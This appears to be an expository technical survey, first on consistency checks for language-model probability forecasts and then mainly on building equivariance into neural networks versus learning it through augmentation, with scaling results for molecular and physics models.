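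For forecasts, the transformation is negating the question. If a model gives a probability p that a candidate will win, it should give 1 − p that the candidate will not. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) counted a pair of answers as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as answering 0.5 to a question and 0.6 to its negation. The early reasoning model o1-mini failed on 58% of pairs from prediction markets and 52% of pairs from news articles. A model can pass this test without forecasting well, for example by answering 50% to every question.

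Averaging can make an inconsistent pair of probabilities consistent. If a model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, averaging 0.5 with 1 − 0.6 gives 0.45 for the event, and so 0.55 for its negation. This lowers the sum of the two squared errors by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. But the squared error for the event alone rises from 0.25 to 0.3025 if the event happens, and falls to 0.2025 if it doesn't.

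Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) show in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that larger gains in accuracy require better forecasts. They started with a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 that searches the news. For each question, they also obtained forecasts for its negation and other related questions. They then trained a smaller language model to revise these forecasts together, using the forecaster's written reasoning. The table compares this method with two others by *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0.

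| Method | Change in inconsistency | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | 82–90% lower | 9.3% lower |
| Moving the forecasts to a consistent set of values | eliminated | 2.8% lower |
| Language model without the training | eliminated | 4.0% higher |

The trained model reduced the squared inconsistency for negation alone from 0.047 to 0.005. The model's improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7% without the written reasoning. The two methods that removed every inconsistency were less accurate than the method that left some.

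Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured consistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. For an event and its negation, the guaranteed profit per unit staked is half the amount by which the sum of the two probabilities differs from 1, so answers of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.05. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of seven events and their negations, all about a stock's return the next day, and also checked the other logical relations between these 14 events. The profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

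The wording of a prompt can change how consistent a model appears. GPT-OSS-120B was more consistent when one prompt asked about both an event and its negation, and almost perfectly consistent when one prompt listed all 14 events. An irrelevant remark in the prompt, such as "my phone battery is at 70%", made it less consistent. Random variation between runs can also look like inconsistency, but it explains little of this model's inconsistency, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. *Latent Coherence* (2026) separates the effects of rewording from lasting inconsistency in a test of another law of probability. Two of the seven frontier models it tested were consistent to within about 2 percentage points on average, while three had lasting inconsistencies that varied from question to question.

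Andrews and Sarkar found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found a less reliable link for negation alone. The correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.60 on questions from prediction markets but −0.36 on questions from news articles, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. Consistency tests cannot detect an error that satisfies the rule being tested. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and whose probabilities are perfectly consistent.

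## Building equivariance in or learning it from data

An unconstrained network can learn a symmetry if its training examples show it. *Augmentation* supplies such examples by transforming the inputs and changing the labels to match, so a pair (x, y) becomes (g·x, φ(g)y) for a randomly chosen g. If the task is invariant, the label stays the same. Otherwise, whoever prepares the data has to know φ, just as the designer of an equivariant network does.

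A wrong φ teaches the network a wrong rule. In *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter*, Navarro and Wilkinson (2026) trained networks to measure how well the rod-shaped molecules in a picture of a liquid crystal line up. Up to a constant factor, the label is the pair (average of cos 2θ, average of sin 2θ), where θ is the angle of a molecule. If all the rods are horizontal, the label is (1, 0). Turning the picture by 45 degrees changes the label to (0, 1), a turn of 90 degrees. So φ turns the label by twice the angle of the picture, and the half turn is in its kernel because a rod has no front or back. Turning the label by the same angle as the picture would teach the network that a half turn changes (1, 0) to (−1, 0), the label for vertical rods.

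Augmentation works with any architecture, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained network has the symmetry. Navarro and Wilkinson compared networks equivariant to between 4 and 256 rotations with unconstrained networks that had about as many weights. The equivariant networks had lower errors, whether or not the unconstrained ones were trained with augmentation, and their errors fell further as the rotations became finer. The networks were all small and used synthetic pictures. Experiments with more data and computation have given mixed results.

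### How augmentation affects training

*Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) compares augmentation with training a constrained network. The transformed copy of a layer's weight matrix W is ρ_out(g)⁻¹ W ρ_in(g). Running the network on g·x gives the same output as running it on x with these transformed weights and then applying φ(g) to the result. If the loss doesn't change when φ(g) transforms both the prediction and the label, augmenting the data therefore amounts to averaging the loss over transformed copies of the weights.

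If the weights are equivariant, every transformed copy of them equals the original. Averaging the gradient over the group then cancels the parts that would break the symmetry and leaves the gradient that a constrained network would follow. The gradient is therefore zero at the same equivariant weights in augmented and constrained training.

The theorem requires averaging over the whole group, and any other restrictions on the layers must fit the group. For example, allowing only filters whose nonzero values form a cross fits the group of quarter turns, because a cross turned by 90 degrees is still a cross. A restriction to a lopsided shape doesn't fit, because turning the shape changes which values are nonzero.

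A stopping point can be stable for the constrained network but unstable for the augmented one. Suppose a network computes (au + bv)² from two numbers u and v, and the correct answer is (u − v)²/4, which doesn't change when u and v swap. The designer also requires the hidden sum au + bv to be invariant to the swap, so a must equal b. The training inputs are (1, 1), with label 0, and (1, −1), with label 1. The constrained network returns 0 for the second input whatever a is, so its squared error is lowest when both weights are zero, where it equals 1.

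Augmented training has zero gradient at this point too, but any small disturbance with a = t and b = −t lowers the error to (4t² − 1)². Training then continues to a = ½ and b = −½, or the reverse, where the error is zero. The resulting function is invariant, although its hidden sum changes sign when the inputs swap. The designer had correctly assumed that the output was invariant but had chosen the wrong transformation for the hidden feature, a choice that augmentation doesn't require.

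Nordenfors and colleagues prove that if equivariant weights are a strictly stable stopping point for augmented training, they are also one for constrained training. So constrained training is the more reliable way to reach equivariant weights, but these weights may not give the lowest error.

They tested the theory on handwritten digits, with invariance to quarter turns. They trained 90 convolutional networks with the equivariance constraint for 250 passes through the training data, then removed the constraint and continued training with augmentation. Networks with cross-shaped filters stayed close to equivariant weights, while those with lopsided filters drifted away. Networks with cross-shaped filters also drifted when each filter was a combination of random filters, which changes the direction of gradient descent. The experiment shows how well augmentation preserves a symmetry but doesn't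 test how well it creates one, since networks normally start from random weights, which are far from equivariant.

### Averaging over networks or over inputs

An *ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks, and it can be more equivariant than its members. Suppose each network starts from random weights with no bias toward any pose and trains on its own random transformations of the data, drawn evenly from the whole group. Then, by the earlier argument about equivariant learning algorithms, the prediction for g·x has the same distribution over training runs as φ(g) applied to the prediction for x.

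The difference f(g·x) − φ(g)f(x) is therefore zero on average over training runs, provided φ is linear. If M networks train independently, averaging their predictions divides the expected squared equivariance error by M. For example, if each network has an expected squared error of 0.04, an ensemble of ten has an expected squared error of 0.004. This result holds at every stage of training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. But the ensemble takes ten times as much computation as a single network, and the result fails if the augmentation covers only part of the group, such as tilts of up to 30 degrees.

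Test-time averaging instead runs a single network on several transformed copies of the input. Averaging over n random transformations reduces the squared equivariance error to about 1/n of its original value, so each additional copy soon makes little difference.

### What transformers learn from a few transformed copies

In practice, training uses a limited number of transformed copies, and some symmetries need more of them than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify *point clouds*, sets of points that outline a shape. One data set contained ten categories of object, and the other contained five classes of artificial shape that differ in properties stretching doesn't change, such as the number of holes.

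The transformers learned invariance to shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of scale from only a few copies. On the object data, shifts and changes of scale were easiest, and combinations such as shifts with rotations were harder. Transformations that change angles, such as shears and uneven stretches, were hardest, and accuracy on them remained lower than on the others even with many copies.

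The learned invariance extended beyond the transformations used in training. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained models on small transformations and tested them on larger ones. DeepSets, a simpler network that processes each point separately and then pools the results, did little better than guessing under large shifts. The transformer stayed much more accurate and came close even to PointNet, which has components built to adjust the pose of its input.

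They traced the rotation invariance to the attention weights. For each point i, attention computes a score for every point j, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses these to average the points' features. Up to a constant factor, the score is xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two points' feature vectors and B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score is proportional to their inner product, which rotations and reflections preserve.

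B need not have exactly this form, because adding the same number to all of a point's scores doesn't change its weights. Scores of 1 and 3, for example, give the same weights as scores of 5 and 7. A rotation therefore has to preserve only the differences among each point's scores. In a transformer trained on 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention weights barely changed when the researchers rotated new objects.

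Inner products may also explain why shears are harder to learn, since shears can change them. For example, the shear that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) maps the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose inner product is 0, to (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose inner product is 1. In three-dimensional space, the basic quantities preserved by every volume-preserving linear map, including shears, are determinants, which combine three vectors, while a single attention score combines only two.

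The transformer handled shifts differently. Many points gave nearly all their attention to the same landmark point, and the resulting features tended to oppose the features they were added to. This has roughly the effect of subtracting the landmark's position, which leaves relative positions that don't change when the whole object shifts. When the researchers removed the connection that adds a layer's input to its output, the network could no longer be both accurate and invariant to shifts.

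Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained transformers to predict arrows perpendicular to an object's surface, which should rotate with the object. Attention returns a weighted sum of vectors. If the weights are invariant and the vectors rotate with the input, the sum rotates too, as in the formula f₁v₁ + … + fₙvₙ from *Scalars are universal*. In the trained networks, the attention weights were nearly invariant. The vectors were approximately equivariant on test objects, although the matrix that produced them would not be equivariant for arbitrary inputs.

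The evidence for these mechanisms comes mainly from measuring the networks' internal activity and training simplified versions. Disrupting a mechanism inside a full trained network would test it directly, but that is left to future work. The transformers also had only two blocks, so larger ones may work differently.

### Equal slopes for colliding objects

Even if a network can learn a symmetry, doing so may take data and computation. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) measured how much in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, using simulated collisions between rigid objects. Each scene contained 3 to 10 objects, whose surfaces had about 5,500 small faces in total. Given the objects at two successive moments, the network had to predict their positions at the next. The direction of gravity was an input that rotated with the scene, so the symmetry under shifts, rotations and reflections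 was exact.

They compared an ordinary transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has a similar structure but is equivariant to these transformations. With practically unlimited data, the best test loss for C arithmetic operations of training was approximately

1.03/C^0.268 for the ordinary transformer,

0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

The experiment covered compute budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. Across this range, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's. The two models' scaling exponents are the same to within their uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show that the advantage grows or shrinks with scale. The ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss.

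That figure overstates the time saved. Brehmer and colleagues counted the operations that the layers theoretically need, but the equivariant transformer used many small steps that ran inefficiently on their hardware. Two models with the same count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, which in the worst case would cancel most of the advantage until someone wrote faster code.

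In a second experiment, they fixed the computation at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of different training examples. The ordinary transformer fell much further behind when data were scarce. Augmentation closed this gap when training ran for thousands of epochs. When training used each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer kept its lower loss, presumably because the scenes were already varied enough that rotating them added little. Augmentation could therefore make up for a lack of data, but it did not make the ordinary transformer use computation as efficiently as the equivariant one.

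The two networks also differed in how best to use more computation. According to the fitted formulas, an ordinary transformer given ten times as much computation should have about 2 times as many weights and train on about 5 times as much data. The equivariant one should have about 4.8 times as many weights and train on about 2.1 times as much data. A comparison that gave both networks the same number of weights, or the same amount of data, could therefore put one at a disadvantage.

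### Different slopes for forces on atoms

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) got another result with molecular data in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained networks on 34 million molecules to predict energies and to predict forces directly. They compared four designs that repeatedly pass information between neighbouring atoms. One is unconstrained, EGNN uses ordinary vectors, eSEN uses features of higher degree, and GemNet-OC uses invariants such as distances, angles and dihedral angles, which involve up to four atoms at a time.

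The loss follows power laws, as in the NequIP experiments. The table leaves out the exponents' minus signs, so a larger exponent means the loss falls faster as data, the number of weights or computation grows.

| Network | Data exponent | Size exponent | Compute exponent | Extra computation to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 130 times |
| EGNN (vectors) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 55 times |
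| GemNet-OC (invariants of up to four atoms) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 15 times |
| eSEN (higher-degree features) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 6 times |

With exponents this different, the gaps between the networks grow with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured real training time on identical hardware, and the slopes again became steeper from the unconstrained network to the higher-order ones, so the equivariant networks kept their advantage in this study despite their slower operations.

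Symmetry alone can't explain the table, because GemNet-OC beat EGNN on all three exponents even though its features are invariant and EGNN's are vectors. GemNet-OC's messages combine information about more atoms and record directions well enough to approximate equivariant functions. The four networks also differ in depth and other design choices. Versions of eSEN offer a cleaner comparison, and their compute exponent improved as the maximum degree rose from 2 to 4. But every version is equivariant, so this comparison measures the value of more detailed directional features, not of equivariance.

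The size of the differences also suggests that something besides symmetry is involved. The average molecule in the data has about 27 atoms, so describing their positions takes about 81 coordinates. In some theories of scaling, the exponent is inversely proportional to the dimension of the data. Removing the three dimensions of rotation would then raise the exponent by only about 4%, but the data exponent more than doubled between the unconstrained network and eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note this mismatch and call for a theory that explains it.

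They also tested three ways of giving the unconstrained network some of the symmetry. The first was a *symmetry loss*, a form of augmentation that adds a training term for the error on five rotated copies of each molecule, with the labels rotated to match. It slightly raised the data exponent and lowered the size exponent, but left the compute exponent unchanged. They estimated that the loss for a given amount of computation rose by nearly 30%, because each molecule now required six predictions instead of one.

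The second test repeated 1% of the data for 100 epochs. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted and stopped following its power law. Randomly rotating the data restored the compute exponent of about 0.14 that the network had with fresh data. As in the collision experiment, augmentation substituted well for more examples. But it didn't give the network eSEN's steeper slope, and the gap between the two kept growing.

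The third was test-time averaging, which lowered the unconstrained network's loss by a constant factor and left its exponent unchanged. Averaging makes the final predictions nearly equivariant, so equivariant predictions alone aren't enough to produce a steeper slope. The steeper slope must come from training under the constraint, from the features the equivariant layers compute, or from other differences between the designs.

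The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that ordinary transformers trained unstably on this task, so they used a simpler network, whose accuracy got worse as they added layers. The equivariant networks kept improving up to 12 to 16 layers. The exponent of 0.14 therefore describes one particular unconstrained design, and a better one might have a larger exponent.

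### AlphaFold 3 and Zatom-1

Some prominent systems have abandoned built-in rotational equivariance. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structures of proteins, had it. Its successor AlphaFold 3 (2024), which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, learns from randomly rotated structures instead. Lippmann and Hamprecht quote its developers as explaining that the architecture didn't need the symmetry and was simpler without it. This is good evidence that a very accurate system can do without the constraint, but it doesn't show whether an equivariant version would have needed less data or computation.

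*ZATOM-1* (Morehead, Cretu and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. Zatom-1 is an ordinary transformer that generates molecules and crystalline materials and predicts their properties. It learns rotations by training on eight rotated copies of each example. The paper also introduces Platom-1, a version with built-in equivariance to the 12 rotations of a tetrahedron. Platom-1 still needs rotated training examples to learn all other rotations.

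Both versions were trained on a standard set of small molecules. Platom-1 had 23 million weights, compared with 80 million for Zatom-1. It reached its best results after 249 epochs, while Zatom-1 took 399, and 95.2% of its generated molecules were chemically valid, compared with 92.9% for Zatom-1.

Platom-1 was still more expensive to train. It keeps 12 versions of each feature, one for each rotation. If it had C features in 12 versions, and Zatom-1 had D features, a linear layer would need

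12C² weights and 144C² multiplications per atom in Platom-1,

D² weights and D² multiplications per atom in Zatom-1.

Setting C = D/12 makes the multiplications equal but gives Platom-1 a twelfth as many weights as Zatom-1. Setting C = D/√12 makes the weights equal but requires 12 times as many multiplications. Morehead and colleagues chose a value in between, with about 3.5 times fewer weights and 3.5 times as much computation. Platom-1 therefore used about 2.2 times as much computation as Zatom-1 to reach its best result (3.5 × 249/399 ≈ 2.2).

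A version of Zatom-1 with 300 million weights required about as much computation per step as Platom-1 and also generated valid molecules 95.2% of the time. But it had trained on materials as well as molecules, which improved the results of smaller versions of Zatom-1. The experiment shows that equivariance can speed up learning per epoch, but not that it reduces total computation.

Platom-1 failed to train on materials because of how the researchers represented the crystals. A crystal is a small cell of atoms that repeats in all directions. Zatom-1 receives the lengths of the cell's edges, the angles between them, and each atom's position as fractions of the edges. None of these numbers changes when the crystal rotates, so an equivariant network treats them all as scalars, and its directional features receive no directional information. The researchers expect that giving Platom-1 ordinary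 coordinates for crystals would solve the problem.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Tests of generated molecules measure bond lengths, angles and similar properties, which don't depend on the molecule's overall orientation. Scores for predicted protein structures generally don't depend on orientation either. A model that wrongly rotates its whole output by 5 degrees scores the same on such tests. But rotating a force by 5 degrees creates an error of about 9% of the force's magnitude, which matters if the best models have errors of only a few percent.

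Zatom-1's results fit this explanation. It set records for generating molecules, but its best average force error on a large molecular data set was 63 millielectronvolts per ångström, compared with 6.8 for eSEN. On a materials data set, it slightly outperformed Orb-v1, another force model without built-in equivariance. The comparison with eSEN doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, because Zatom-1 is a general-purpose model that first learned to generate molecules and materials, whereas eSEN is designed to predict energies and forces.

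The choice of competitor may also matter. Brehmer and colleagues found the same slope for two transformers, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found very different slopes for networks that pass messages between neighbours. If attention learns rotations as easily as the point-cloud experiments suggest, an ordinary transformer should lose less without a constraint than a simple message-passing network. Neither scaling study tested this, and their tasks also differ, so it remains a hypothesis.

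Either approach can do better, depending on the data. An unconstrained network trained repeatedly on a few examples does badly without augmentation, but augmentation removes much of its disadvantage. Lippmann and Hamprecht cite experiments with local standard poses in which the exactly equivariant models improved faster as data increased, while augmentation gave better accuracy on small data sets. A model that improves faster can still have a higher error at some scales. On the curves that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted, GemNet-OC has a lower loss than eSEN below about 10¹⁶ operations and a higher loss above that.

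The computing time equivariance requires depends on hardware and software. eSEN, for example, speeds up its tensor products with the method mentioned earlier, which replaces rotations in space with rotations about one axis. People's time matters too. Lippmann and Hamprecht point out that equivariant networks have less standardised training methods and can require careful tuning, and that developing and debugging a model may cost more than the computation.

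Gruver and colleagues argue from their results on image classifiers that designers can be more selective about adding constraints, especially when a task needs only approximate equivariance.

Developers of atomic models still use both approaches. Santos-Escriche and colleagues list EquiformerV3 (2026) among transformers with built-in rotational equivariance, and Orb-v3 (2025) among force models that only encourage it through an extra loss term. In September 2026, Lippmann and Hamprecht described relaxing or dropping the equivariance constraint as a re-emerging pattern in molecular machine learning, and they considered the evidence too mixed for a general rule for or against it.

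The debate is mostly about rotations, which are relatively easy to sample. For any given rotation, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 5,000 random rotations lies within 15 degrees of it. But the atoms of a 50-atom molecule can be listed in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, and a training set could include only a tiny fraction of them. All the networks in both scaling studies, including those called unconstrained, therefore have equivariance to reordering built in.
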